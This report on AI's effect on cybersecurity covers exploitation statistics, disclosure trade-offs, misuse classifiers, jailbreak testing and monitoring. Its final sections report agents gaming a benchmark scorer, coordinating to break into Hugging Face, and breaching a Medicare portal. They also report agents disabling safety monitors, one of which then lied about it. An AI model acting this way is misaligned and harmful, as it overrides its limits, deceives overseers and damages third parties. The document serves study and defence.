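The falling share of flaws that are exploited suggests that attackers are not using every new discovery, but it is a poor measure of exposure because publishing thousands of flaws that nobody attacks lowers the share without protecting any machines. VulnCheck's *The 1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report* (2026), which uses a broader catalogue than CISA's, reports that newly exploited flaws equalled 1.9% of the number published in the first half of 2025 and 1.4% a year later. Applied to Epoch AI's totals for published flaws, those percentages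 imply that the number of exploited flaws rose by roughly 10%, from about 450 to 495.

These catalogues could be growing because of more attacks or better detection. If more companies watch for break-ins, or use AI to search their records for signs of one, they will notice exploitation they would once have missed. A change in CISA's procedures could also speed up additions. However, CISA's catalogue may undercount recent exploitation, because CISA waits for evidence of an attack before adding a flaw and may add flaws published this autumn later.

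Even a perfect catalogue of exploited flaws would not measure exposure, because it lists each flaw once, whether attackers used it against one company or 10,000. Exposure could fall while the catalogue grew, for example if owners patched each flaw sooner and attackers therefore needed more of them.

Google's data cover a smaller set of attacks. Greig (2026) reports in The Record that Google counted 141 exploited flaws in the first eight months of 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025. The monthly average rose from 10.5 to 18, and the monthly average for zero-days rose from eight to 11. If the larger figures include the zero-days, n-days rose from two or three a month to about seven, which would fit the evidence that attackers use agents to study published fixes. However, Google Threat Intelligence Group cautions in its review of 2025 zero-days that its numbers cover only the exploitation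 it tracked, so some of the increase may reflect changes in what Google could detect.

Researchers disagree about whether AI is helping attackers or defenders more. Guo, Potter and colleagues predicted in *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape* (2025) that AI would favour attackers in the short term. But VulnCheck's Garrity argues from the 2026 data that, so far, frontier models are more likely to help defenders strengthen software than to help attackers find flaws first (Infosecurity Magazine, *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild, Research Shows*).

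VulnCheck found evidence of exploitation for 14 of 1,061 flaws discovered with AI tools, or 1.3%, which is close to its ratio for flaws in general. Attackers had exploited one of 126 published flaws from Project Glasswing. By these counts, disclosure has rarely led to known attacks so far, but the counts don't measure how many attacks the fixes prevented.

### Breaches and ransomware

Breach statistics come closer to measuring damage, but exploiting flaws is only one way attackers get into an organisation. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro, 2026) collects figures from two reports published in 2025. Verizon found that 20% of breaches began with an exploited flaw and 22% with stolen or misused login details. Mandiant found that attackers exploited a flaw to get in in 33% of the cases where it could identify the method of entry.

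Pesoli and colleagues also point out that attackers choose the easiest route. If fleets made exploitation harder, some attackers would turn to stolen passwords, so total breaches would fall by less than breaches that began with an exploited flaw. The share of breaches that began this way could also fall just because phishing had become more common.

According to Tenable (2026), a security company that contributed an analysis to Verizon's 2026 report, organisations are taking longer to patch flaws that attackers already exploit, while more flaws need urgent attention. Both trends increase exposure. Much of the data probably predates Mythos Preview, so the trends are better evidence of an existing problem than of harm from the new models.

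CISA's catalogue of attacked vulnerabilities marks the flaws known to be used by ransomware gangs, which lock or steal an organisation's data and demand payment. KBY Technologies found 28 such flaws among the 2026 additions and 29 in the same period of 2025. The 2026 figure will probably grow, because CISA seems to add many of the marks later. heise online's *CISA catalog of attacked vulnerabilities grew by 20 percent in 2025* counted only 24 for the whole of 2025, fewer than KBY found for part of that year. Even if the number of flaws is stable, the number of victims per flaw could be rising. Victim counts are also biased, because gangs often publish the names of victims who refuse to pay, while others may never report the attack.

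Townsend (2026) reports in *High-Severity Flaws Exploited in Three Days as Ransomware Dominates Q3* that the security company Rapid7 saw AI in 8% of the incidents it tracked between July and September. This figure probably underestimates AI's role, since investigators usually can't tell from an exploit whether a person or a model wrote it.

None of these statistics shows that exposure has fallen. They also can't show how many of the flaws defenders fixed would otherwise have led to attacks, a question that long predates AI agents.

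### Can defenders run out of flaws to find?

Finding a flaw should make the next one harder to find, because fewer remain, and it may stop an attacker from using the flaw that was found. Rescorla doubted both benefits. If years of searching had depleted the supply of flaws, the rate of discovery in a given program should have fallen over time, but Rescorla could not rule out that it had stayed constant.

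*The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting* (Ozment, 2005) found signs that the pool of undiscovered vulnerabilities was shrinking in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its careful security reviews. *Milk or Wine* (Ozment and Schechter, 2006) repeated the analysis with more data, covering seven and a half years and looking separately at flaws present from the start. Reports of those flaws became less frequent, though more slowly than Ozment had first estimated. Half of the flaws took at least 2.6 years to be found.

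This is evidence that persistent searching can improve old code. But OpenBSD isn't typical, and a fall in reports could also mean that people lost interest in the old code.

Mozilla has suggested that a program's flaws may be finite, so defenders could eventually find nearly all of them. *There's only so much code* (Dontje, 2026) argues similarly about software in general that models are finding familiar kinds of flaws in decades of old code, so discoveries should decline once that backlog is gone. Talos compares this to the history of format-string flaws, a type of mistake in how programs print text. Researchers recognised the type in 2000, and discoveries rose until 2005 and then fell.

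Any program has a finite number of flaws at a given moment, but it is unclear whether defenders can find most of them before developers add more. Firefox's results so far don't show that its flaws are running out. Mozilla's search with Mythos Preview found far more flaws than its earlier search, including 180 of high severity. Pesoli and colleagues report that Mozilla fixed 423 Firefox security bugs from all sources in April 2026. A stronger model can find flaws that an earlier one missed, so the evidence of depletion would be clearer if the same model found fewer flaws each time it searched the same code with the same effort.

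The overlap between two searches can give a rough idea of how many flaws remain. Ecologists use this method to count fish. They mark one catch, release it, and see how many marked fish turn up in the next. Anthropic's comparison of independent and cooperating agents on 15 projects allows a similar estimate. In the core code, the independent agents found 21 flaws and the cooperating group found about 133, with 12 in common. This suggests a total of

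$$\frac{21 \times 133}{12} \approx 230$$

The two searches together found about 142 flaws, so around 90 would remain. The real number is probably higher, because the method assumes every flaw is equally easy to find. Both searches will tend to find the easy ones, which increases the overlap and lowers the estimate. The estimate also excludes flaws that Mythos Preview can't find but a later model could.

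Epoch AI's monthly totals may show an early sign of a plateau. The number of published flaws grew by 26% in August, 22% in September, 14% in October and 1% in November. But the limited number of people available to check and publish flaws could also explain the slowdown. Empirical Security's *Looking for the AI vulnerability flood* stresses that issuing a CVE identifier is a human process, and Anthropic's growing backlog shows that publication can slow while discovery continues.

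Even if old code runs out of flaws, new code will contain more. Talos expects developers to use AI to check new code before release. That could permanently reduce the supply of flaws, but it may not if AI also leads developers to write much more code with less review.

### How often do two parties find the same flaw?

Even if software has an endless supply of flaws, fixing one can prevent an attack if an attacker would otherwise have found it. Rescorla considered this unlikely for most flaws, because software seemed to contain so many and people had found so few. Cramer (2004) objected on the Bugtraq security mailing list that this underestimated the chance of rediscovery. Another critic said that, in practice, the bugs different people find are strongly correlated. Rescorla replied that the frequency of rediscovery was an open question that needed more study.

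A 2017 RAND study of a private collection of zero-days estimated that outsiders found and disclosed about 5.7% of them within a year. In *Taking Stock*, published the same year, Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris estimated a higher rate of 15% to 20% a year, based on more than 4,300 flaws, mostly in browsers and other widely studied software.

Both studies could be right about the flaws they examined. The owners of RAND's collection wanted flaws that would stay secret, and RAND could detect a rediscovery only if somebody made it public. Herr and colleagues studied programs that attract many bug hunters, who submit duplicate reports. Neither study measured how often attackers find what defenders have found, because attackers rarely announce their discoveries.

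Agents probably raise the rate at which different people find the same flaw, as the duplicate reports to Linux maintainers suggest. Participants at a CVE Program meeting described the same problem (*CVE AI Conference Meeting Notes*, 2026). Hinton writes that some researchers now publish flaws immediately because they assume that if one AI can find a flaw, any AI can. That assumption is too strong, because different models, and even two runs of one model, often find different flaws.

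There is less evidence that attackers are more often finding flaws before defenders do. VulnCheck found that 23.4% of newly exploited flaws in the first half of 2026 were attacked on or before the day they were published, down from 28.9% in 2025. Rosendahl's similar measure, based on CISA's catalogue, rose by two percentage points. Agents could raise such a figure by helping attackers find more zero-days, or lower it by helping them exploit more published flaws.

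The Glasswing flaws don't show whether exposure has fallen either. Attackers were known to have exploited only one of the 126 published, but other attacks may have gone unnoticed. More importantly, because of the fixes, nobody can now observe whether attackers would have found those flaws over the next five years.

### When finding a flaw lowers exposure

Rescorla compares reporting a flaw with keeping quiet about it. In a hypothetical example, the flaw affects 10,000 systems, and their owners install the fix at a steady rate over the 63 days after it becomes available.

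If defenders find the flaw first and publish a patch, attackers study it and start exploiting the flaw one day later. Exposure is then

$$10{,}000 \times \frac{62^2}{2 \times 63} \approx 305{,}000 \text{ system-days}$$

If attackers find the vulnerability first, they use it secretly for 44 days before a patch comes out. All 10,000 systems are exposed during that time, which adds up to 440,000 system-days. Patching then takes 63 days, and on average half the systems are still exposed during that period, which adds 315,000 system-days for a total of 755,000.

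If defenders say nothing and nobody else ever finds the flaw, exposure is zero. If attackers would find it with probability $p$, silence leads to an expected exposure of $755{,}000p$, while disclosure leads to 305,000. Disclosure is better only if

$$p > \frac{305{,}000}{755{,}000} \approx 40\%$$

Faster installation lowers this threshold considerably.

| Days until every system has the fix | Exposure if defenders find it first | Exposure if attackers find it first | Chance of rediscovery needed |
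|---|---|---|---|
| 365 | 1,815,000 | 2,265,000 | 80% |
| 63 | 305,000 | 755,000 | 40% |
| 30 | 140,000 | 590,000 | 24% |
| 14 | 60,000 | 510,000 | 12% |
| 7 | 26,000 | 475,000 | 5% |

When owners patch within a week, discovering a vulnerability reduces expected exposure even if attackers had only a small chance of finding it themselves. When owners take a year, the same discovery probably does more harm than good. Search fleets are therefore more valuable for a browser that updates itself than for industrial equipment that owners rarely update.

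Faster exploit writing has the opposite effect. If attackers needed 14 days to write an exploit from the patch, disclosure would cause about 191,000 system-days of exposure under the 63-day schedule, and the threshold would be 25%. Agents cut that delay to one day, which raises the threshold to 40%.

They also raise $p$, because more attackers can search. If 10 groups each have an independent 5% chance of finding the flaw, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 40%, and with 20 groups it is about 64%. The combined chance would be lower if the groups used the same model, because their searches would overlap more.

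How long the flaw would otherwise remain in use also matters. If the annual chance of rediscovery were constant, the cumulative chance would reach 40% in almost nine years at RAND's rate of 5.7%, and in a little over three years at the 15% from Herr and colleagues. Both rates include discoveries by people who aren't attackers, so the periods would be longer for attackers alone.

But discoveries by other defenders also weaken the case for silence. Another defender may report the flaw next month, and the patch will then create the same risk. If there is a 30% chance that another defender would find the flaw before any attacker does, the expected exposure from silence is at least 30% of 305,000, and the threshold for $p$ falls from 40% to 28%. Keeping a flaw secret becomes less realistic as more defenders run agents.

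The example also assumes that attackers exploit every patched flaw, but they ignore most of them. If they used only one patch in ten, disclosure would lead to an expected exposure of about 30,500, and the threshold would fall to 4%. This makes disclosure look much better for an average flaw, but $p$ must then be the chance that attackers both find the flaw and use it. For a flaw that attackers are eager to exploit, the original 40% threshold is more relevant.

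### Studies that could isolate the effect of agents

Empirical Security used a statistical model to estimate when growth in published flaws sped up across all CVE publishers. The estimated month was October 2022, well before AI models could find flaws in large numbers. Of the 100 organisations that publish the most CVE records, only 24 had sped up measurably in the 18 months before the analysis, which apparently predates most of the 2026 surge. The analysis is a useful check on claims that AI explains all the growth, but it doesn't compare organisations that use agents with those that don't, and it measures publication, not exposure.

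Projects join scanning programmes at different times, so a stronger study could compare changes in each project's exposure with changes in similar projects that hadn't joined yet. The main difficulty is that programmes tend to choose important software, which attackers also prefer. Scanning can also affect exposure in the comparison projects. Repairs to shared libraries protect them too, which hides some of the programme's benefit, and attackers may move to them, which makes the programme look better than it is.

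CodeMender's connection to OSS-Fuzz allows a narrower comparison. Only some reports of memory flaws in C and C++ programs come with a patch, so researchers could check whether maintainers now fix the flaws reported with a patch faster than other flaws in the same projects. This would measure how much an attached patch speeds up fixes, but not how soon users install them.

The most convincing design would be a randomised trial. Anthropic already has more findings than it can report, so it could randomise the order in which it reports findings of equal severity. Researchers could then compare exposure from flaws reported early with exposure from those not yet reported. They could also measure how often other people, including attackers, find the unreported flaws.

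Such a trial would have to be large, because attackers exploit so few flaws. Suppose they normally exploit 1.4% and early reporting halves this. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, the trial would need about 3,300 flaws in each group, slightly more in total than the 6,009 that Anthropic's outside reviewers had confirmed by November. Researchers would need fewer flaws if they measured how many systems remained vulnerable, as Censys does for PHP. Delaying a report for the sake of the trial would be unethical, so researchers could randomize the order only of findings that would have had to wait anyway. They would report any flaw under attack to its maintainers immediately.

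## Automated monitoring of people who use a model

Besides repairing software, defenders can use AI to watch for people who misuse a model. A developer can do this without waiting for anyone else to install a patch.

### From refusal to ban

Developers first train the model to decline dangerous requests, such as requests for ransomware. Training alone is unreliable because users can often find wording the model will accept. Researchers call a technique that gets around a model's safeguards a jailbreak or bypass.

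The next layer is classifiers, smaller AI systems that check requests and answers during the conversation. They are the main safeguard on Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026. Fable 5 has the same underlying model as Mythos 5, the restricted successor to Mythos Preview, but much stricter limits on security work. When its classifiers flag a request, a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead, and the user gets a notice. According to SC Media, Anthropic trained the classifiers partly on attacks from automated red-teamers, programs that try to defeat the safeguards.

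Other checks run after the model has answered. They can use larger models, since no user is waiting, and they can compare many conversations. Anthropic stores all traffic to its strongest models for 30 days, partly to detect attacks spread over many requests. Human investigators examine suspicious accounts, and the company bans those it finds malicious. Their findings can also help improve the classifiers and the model's training.

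Few of these layers are agents in the strict sense. A classifier labels text without using tools or planning further steps. The automated red-teamers come closer. In one of Anthropic's tests, a red-teamer had 400 turns to get a model to complete a task and could rewind or restart the conversation whenever the safeguards blocked it.

### Why security requests are hard to sort

Attackers and defenders often ask a model for the same thing. In an example from OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026), a user asks for a working exploit for a published flaw in React. An administrator could use it to check that a patch works, and an attacker could use it to break into unpatched servers. The standard version of GPT-5.5 refuses and offers safer help, such as a tool that looks for vulnerable versions. If OpenAI has verified that the user is a defender, the same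 model writes the exploit.

An attacker can also split a task into parts that look innocent. One conversation might be about the software a company uses, another about a recent patch, and a third about a program that sends network messages. A classifier that checks each conversation separately is unlikely to block any of them.

Anthropic sorts security requests to Fable 5 into four categories. "Dual use" means that a request could serve either attack or defence.

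| Category | Examples | What the classifiers should do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, other malware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block everything |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing exploits, finding flaws that other widely available models miss | Block for now, until Anthropic can better limit access to trusted users |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other models can also find | Allow many requests but block a large fraction |
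| Benign use | Secure coding, installing patches, studying logs after an attack | Allow |

The two kinds of vulnerability search are especially hard to tell apart because, when a user asks the model to review code, nobody yet knows whether the code contains a flaw that other models would miss. The classifiers must either predict this from the request or evaluate the answer once the model has started producing it.

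### The safety margin

Classifiers make mistakes, so a developer has to decide how suspicious a request must look before blocking it. Suppose a classifier scores requests from 0 to 100. Most harmful requests score above 70, but a few well-disguised ones score around 50. Blocking everything above 70 would miss the disguised requests. Lowering the threshold to 40 would catch them, but it would also block many harmless requests that score between 40 and 70.

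Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls this extra band of blocked requests a "safety margin". Anthropic made it much larger for Fable 5 than for earlier models. The margin also limits the damage from minor jailbreaks, because a user who gets slightly past the classifier may unblock only the harmless requests in it, while the dangerous ones stay blocked.

At launch, Fable 5 fell back to Opus 4.8 in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. That figure includes fallbacks for security, biology, chemistry and attempts to copy the model's abilities. It is a poor measure of the cost to security workers, because most users never ask about security. If security workers account for 3% of sessions and the model falls back in every one of them, the average could still be 3%. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* describes fallback rates that varied widely between benchmarks and reached 100% on ProgramBench.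 As a result, several independent organisations could not fully evaluate the model.

Later versions of Fable block less. Anthropic widened the safety margin for Fable 5.1 because the model was better at security tasks, but still reported fewer false alarms than Fable 5 had at launch. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Fable 5.2, released in November, had about 55% fewer blocks than Fable 5.1 in early testing, with security blocks down about 60%.

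Anthropic says the safeguards on Fable 5.2 are as robust as before. If so, the classifiers have become better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. But blocks would also fall if Anthropic had narrowed its safety margin, so the claim depends on tests in which people try to break the safeguards. OpenAI's account of GPT-5.5 includes no block rate to compare with these figures, and OpenAI has since released stronger models.

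### How well the safeguards held

Anthropic and outside testers tried to break Fable 5's safeguards before its release. They mainly looked for a universal jailbreak, which unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviour. An external bug bounty produced none in more than 1,000 hours. Outside red-teaming organisations also found none for long tasks, although the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief first test.

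Another outside partner sent Fable 5 single harmful requests about planning attacks, writing exploits and avoiding detection. The model complied with none of them, even when the partner used any of 30 public jailbreaks. This is useful evidence about casual misuse, but weaker evidence about determined attackers, who would keep trying and learn from each refusal.

Automated red-teaming imitates such an attacker better. In Anthropic's 400-turn test, Fable 5 resisted jailbreaks better than the company's earlier public models. The test used mostly simple tasks, some as simple as encrypting files on a remote server. Anthropic had not yet seen a successful jailbreak on more complex and realistic tasks.

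Amazon researchers found a way to make Fable 5 identify several vulnerabilities and, in one case, demonstrate an exploit. Their report led to the model's temporary suspension in June. Anthropic then found that every other model it tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases but also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging.

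### Rating a bypass

The US government considered Amazon's finding serious enough to impose export controls, while Anthropic regarded it as minor. The industry had no agreed way to rate the severity of a jailbreak, so Anthropic began drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The proposed Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below it.

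| Criterion | A jailbreak scores high if |
|---|---|
| Capability gain | It gives attackers abilities well beyond those of existing tools |
| Breadth | The same technique works for many targets or types of attack |
| Ease of weaponisation | Turning it into a working attack takes little effort or skill with AI models |
| Discoverability | The technique is public or easy to find |

The four scores add up to a provisional level. If the capability gain is zero, the jailbreak is CJS-0 regardless of its other scores. Reviewers may raise the level, for example if no fix is likely soon, but they are not allowed to lower it.

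Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in a widely used logging library that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak would have been serious if it had let a model find Log4Shell before anyone else could. The same jailbreak would rate CJS-0 today because every scanner already detects the flaw. Amazon's technique would also score at or near zero for capability gain if Anthropic's comparison with other models is right.

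This approach helps a developer decide which jailbreak to fix first, but it is less suitable for measuring the total danger from AI. If a competitor released an equally capable model with weaker safeguards, a jailbreak of the first model would get a lower rating even though attackers had gained a new tool.

### False alarms and repeated signals

Even an accurate classifier produces mostly false alarms when misuse is rare. Suppose people hold one million sessions with a model, and 100 of them are malicious. The classifier detects 99% of the malicious sessions and wrongly flags 1% of the others. That gives 99 true alarms and 9,999 false ones, so the share of alarms that are real is

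$$\frac{99}{99 + 9{,}999} \approx 1\%$$

Perfect detection would add only one true alarm. Reducing the false-alarm rate to 0.1% would remove about 9,000 false alarms, leaving roughly one real alarm in every 11.

Whether 9,999 false alarms are acceptable depends on how the provider responds to them. Getting an answer from a weaker model is a minor inconvenience for an innocent user, but losing an account can interrupt their work. Having a person review every alarm in this example would take almost 1,700 hours at 10 minutes each.

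Combining alarms over time helps because attackers usually need more than one session. Suppose the million sessions come from 50,000 accounts with 20 sessions each, and five of those accounts produce all the malicious sessions. The developer now investigates an account only after a certain number of alarms.

| Alarms needed | Innocent accounts flagged | Malicious accounts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 9,100 | 5 |
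| 2 | about 840 | 5 |
| 3 | about 50 | 5 |
| 4 | about 2 | 5 |

The table assumes that false alarms occur at random among innocent users, but security workers trigger far more than others. If 100 accounts belonged to penetration testers who set off a false alarm in half of their sessions, nearly all 100 would reach four alarms. Investigators would need other evidence to distinguish these testers from attackers, such as whether their clients own the systems they test.

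Careful attackers can also keep their alarm rate down. An attacker who triggers an alarm in only 10% of sessions has a 13% chance of reaching four alarms in 20 sessions. Lowering the threshold from four alarms to two raises the chance to 61%, but the developer must then investigate hundreds of innocent accounts. Attackers can also spread their work over many accounts, which the developer must link before it can combine their alarms.

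### A model that assesses its own conversations

*Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a method Anthropic has used since June to collect such signals from the model itself. After each answer, the system adds a short instruction telling the model to assess the conversation. The assessment records whether the user may have asked for something harmful, the kind of harm and whether the model refused. It also includes a priority score for human review and a one-sentence explanation.

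An example in 新智元's *难怪Claude突然封号！Anthropic自曝* (2026), a sensational but detailed Chinese press account, shows why the whole conversation matters. A user who claims to be running a company security exercise makes an ordinary request for a program that encrypts a folder. The user then asks that the program also delete the originals, leave a ransom note and spread to other computers. The model complies, but in a hidden assessment it labels the program ransomware and assigns it the highest priority, 10.

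At a 1% false-alarm rate, self-assessment on Fable 5 flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier rated potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones. These figures measure agreement with the other classifier, so they don't count misuse that both missed. More capable models do better. In a comparison that 新智元 describes, the smallest of four models caught about 16% of violations and the largest 96%, at the same false-alarm rate. Because the model has already processed the conversation, self-assessment adds only about 10 tokens per answer on average and less than 2% to computing costs.

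Self-assessment runs silently because an immediate block would show an attacker which wording to change. Anthropic tested both approaches on 24 prohibited tasks. Immediately blocking suspicious conversations reduced the success rate from 79% to 54%, while silent assessment flagged 21 of the 24 attempts. The test was small, and the two results aren't directly comparable, because a block can prevent harm, while a silent flag lets the user keep the harmful answer until somebody acts on it.

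Each night, the system groups the high-priority flags by organisation and sends them to human reviewers. More than half of the violating organisations found this way had triggered no other safeguard in the previous month, which is good evidence that the method catches violations the other safeguards miss. But a nightly list can be too slow. In September, a group of agents carried out a mass theft of login details in under six hours, so the theft could have been over before anyone read that night's list.

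O'Shei (2026), in *Claude self-assessment trades independence for context*, objects that the same model both answers and judges. A jailbreak that persuades the model to help may also affect its assessment, while a separate classifier is at least isolated from the persuasion. Anthropic partly addressed this by training the model on conversations in which it had complied with harmful requests and rewarding only accurate assessments. The ransomware example shows that a model can comply and still report the user, but not that it would do so when an attacker knows about the assessment and tries to manipulate it, so separate classifiers remain useful.

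### What bans can show

Developers publish some of their findings in threat reports. Anthropic analysed 832 accounts that it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026), the users of 67.3% of these accounts had used AI to build offensive tools such as malware. Anthropic concluded that technical skill no longer separates the most dangerous users from the rest, and that how well they coordinate AI across the stages of an attack matters more. The company updated its classifiers to look for signs of such coordination.

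Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. CyberScoop's examples include a Russian-aligned espionage campaign against more than 20 organisations and a group of Chinese undergraduates who produced exploits. Reuters' *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026) notes that people often supervised the AI instead of carrying out the attack themselves.

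Only one of the cases, an attempt to copy a model's abilities, involved Fable or a Mythos-class model. The stronger safeguards could explain this, but Fable 5 was available for only about two of the nine months, and attackers may have found cheaper models good enough. Anthropic chose the cases because they were notable, so the cases can't be used to estimate how common each kind of misuse is.

The number of bans does not measure how much misuse a developer prevented. A developer that catches half of 1,000 attackers bans 500, and so does one that catches a tenth of 5,000, but the second leaves 4,500 attackers on its service instead of 500. One person may also hold several of the banned accounts, and a ban after a theft counts the same as one before it.

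Developers could measure prevention better by having testers run realistic attacks from ordinary-looking accounts. The developers would then know how many attacks there were, what share each layer caught, and how far the testers got before they were banned.

Even a timely ban prevents little if the attacker moves to another model. There is little direct evidence on how often this happens, because a developer sees only what people do on its own service. The exploit_agent system's choice of models and Madhavapeddy's move from Claude Fable to DeepSeek show that switching can be easy, but neither case involved a known ban.

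Anthropic shares some intelligence with other companies. If developers compared details of banned accounts, such as payment information or server addresses, they could estimate how many banned users reappear on a competitor's service. The estimate would miss users who had switched to running an open-weight model on their own computers.

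## Harm caused by agents with security skills

Developers watch for people who misuse their models, but an agent with security skills can also do damage that no user asked for. Besides filing false reports and writing faulty patches, it can exceed its task, for example by breaking into a computer that nobody asked it to test. An outsider can hijack it with text that it mistakes for instructions, and a thief can steal its passwords or its list of unpatched flaws. Overreach, hijacking and theft each need their own protection, because even an agent that never exceeds its task may have its list stolen.

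### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where AI developers share models and data. OpenAI calls it the first known case of a group of agents attacking without authorisation.

OpenAI was testing these agents' ability to attack software, using ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 tasks. In each task, an agent must exploit a particular flaw in a program and retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves it got in. OpenAI had switched off the classifiers that normally block dangerous security work, to measure the models' full ability. About 95% of the agents involved ran an unreleased research model trained to be highly persistent. The others ran the publicly available model GPT-5.6 Sol with its usual safeguards removed.

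*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, by Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), is the most detailed outside account. Two of them work at METR, which evaluates AI models, and the third works at the safety organisation Redwood Research. OpenAI gave them about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' written reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents exchanged.

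OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone. Some were assigned flaws that could not be exploited. On 8 July, one of these agents set up a message board that others could find. More than 50 agents were using it within a few hours, and about 1,200 had joined by 13 July. One coordinator handed out hundreds of assignments, and the agents that accepted them often delegated parts to others.

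The group soon worked out how ExploitGym generates its flags, so any agent could produce the right one without exploiting anything. But the agents believed that a model would read their transcripts and fail any agent that had cheated. They spent most of the next few days searching for ways to make a cheat look legitimate.

On 10 July, an agent found working Hugging Face passwords somebody had left exposed on the internet. The next day, it found a way to make Hugging Face's servers reveal private data. After another agent confirmed the method, hundreds of others abandoned their projects to join the attack. In total, about 700 agents took part, including over 90% of the 533 that had already been on the board for at least four hours.

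The agents took under 13 hours to go from running code in one part of Hugging Face's systems to having administrator access to several groups of servers. OpenAI reports that they ran code on 41 production workers, the processes that handle users' datasets, and downloaded four private code repositories. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* (Dubach, 2026) reports that Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 agent actions and found that the agents had reached five customer datasets, which seemed to be related to benchmarks. The company found no unauthorised software change that had reached users, although one agent had altered a private repository and submitted the change for approval.

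Hugging Face cut off the intruders on 13 July and announced the break-in three days later, without knowing who was responsible. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI didn't know either. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own systems on 19 July, when agents gained extensive control over part of its research infrastructure, and connected the two incidents the next day.

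OpenAI had missed earlier warnings. On 27 June, an alert led its staff to an ExploitGym run in which agents were already using an improvised message board, but the on-call staff advised that the run did not need to be stopped. On 5 July, staff found that agents had taken over a server that supplied software packages. They rebuilt it, and testing resumed on 7 July. OpenAI acknowledges that some of these signals could have led to an earlier response. It has since stopped all training and use of the research model.

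### Why the agents attacked

OpenAI says the agents were trying to cheat by finding solutions online. Wijk and colleagues conclude that most wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked so they could fool it. The second explanation fits the events better, because the agents could already produce the flags and many were confident that their own task had no legitimate solution. The agents recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but they joined because they thought it would help the group. They were also generally inclined to help their peers.

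OpenAI had never switched on the transcript check that the agents were trying to defeat. They could have submitted the flags and passed.

The conclusion about motive has some weaknesses. The transcripts were too long for three people to read, so Wijk and colleagues relied on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, to read them. These agents made mistakes and often adopted the point of view of the agents they were studying. OpenAI also limited the investigation to events before 14 July and excluded how the behaviour arose in training.

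In its own review, OpenAI described a training task in which an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. The agent gained access to the original, copied it and received a reward, which made similar behaviour more likely. OpenAI found that such cheating increased during the training runs that led to the research model.

Impossible tasks seem to have been another cause. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 (22%) that no model has ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was nearly 50 times as likely to come up as a solved one. Some of the 198 may be very hard rather than impossible. Agents that could work for longer were also more likely to join the board.

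### What the case implies for defensive fleets

The break-in shows that agents can attack a real company without a person directing them, and that copies of a model may help each other do it. The test is not a basis for estimating how often defensive fleets would behave this way, because it combined an experimental model with disabled safeguards and impossible tasks.

OpenAI later repeated the ExploitGym tests with the harness and standing instructions that it uses in its products. In preliminary results, the tendency to attack infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100. OpenAI ran these tests itself, after it knew what to look for, but they suggest that ordinary deployment is much safer than the conditions in July.

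A low rate per agent can still be a problem in a large fleet. If one agent in 1,000 would start such an attack, a fleet of 10,000 would almost certainly contain at least one. If safeguards cut the rate to one in 100,000, the chance falls to about 10%, but it rises to 63% if the fleet grows to 100,000 agents. One such agent may be enough to cause a problem if others can find its messages and join in.

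Defensive agents also get impossible tasks. A "prover" agent, which must trigger suspected flaws, will sometimes receive one that doesn't exist. The fleet's operators can probably make cheating less likely by accepting "I could not reproduce this" as an answer.

### The Medicare portal and the weakened monitors

An agent can use its security skills during a task unrelated to security. On 19 June 2026, an internal OpenAI agent that was researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from documents tabled in parliament. The agent had first tried and failed to get non-public data from a government health institute, and then retrieved public and non-public data from the Medicare portal. Like the agents in July, it lacked the usual safeguards of a public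 model. OpenAI told the government that it had found no evidence of access to patient records or personal information.

OpenAI's slow response was also a problem. It had documented the breach by 12 August, after reviewing billions of agent runs, but didn't email the responsible agency until 10 September, 83 days after the breach. The email went to an inbox for tips from the public, where staff first saw it about a day and a half later. Hollingworth reports in *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* (2026) that three other government systems may also have been compromised. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised for the unauthorised access and its handling of the response.

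On 20 October, OpenAI described two cases in which agents weakened its safety monitoring during internal coding work. According to The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026), a GPT-6.1 Sol agent switched off security alerts on 3 October while fixing a testing system. It had been told not to send messages on the workplace chat app, so it may have treated the alerts as messages. Three days later, a GPT-6 Astra agent removed its own monitor while copying code from another project, then told the programmer it had not done so.

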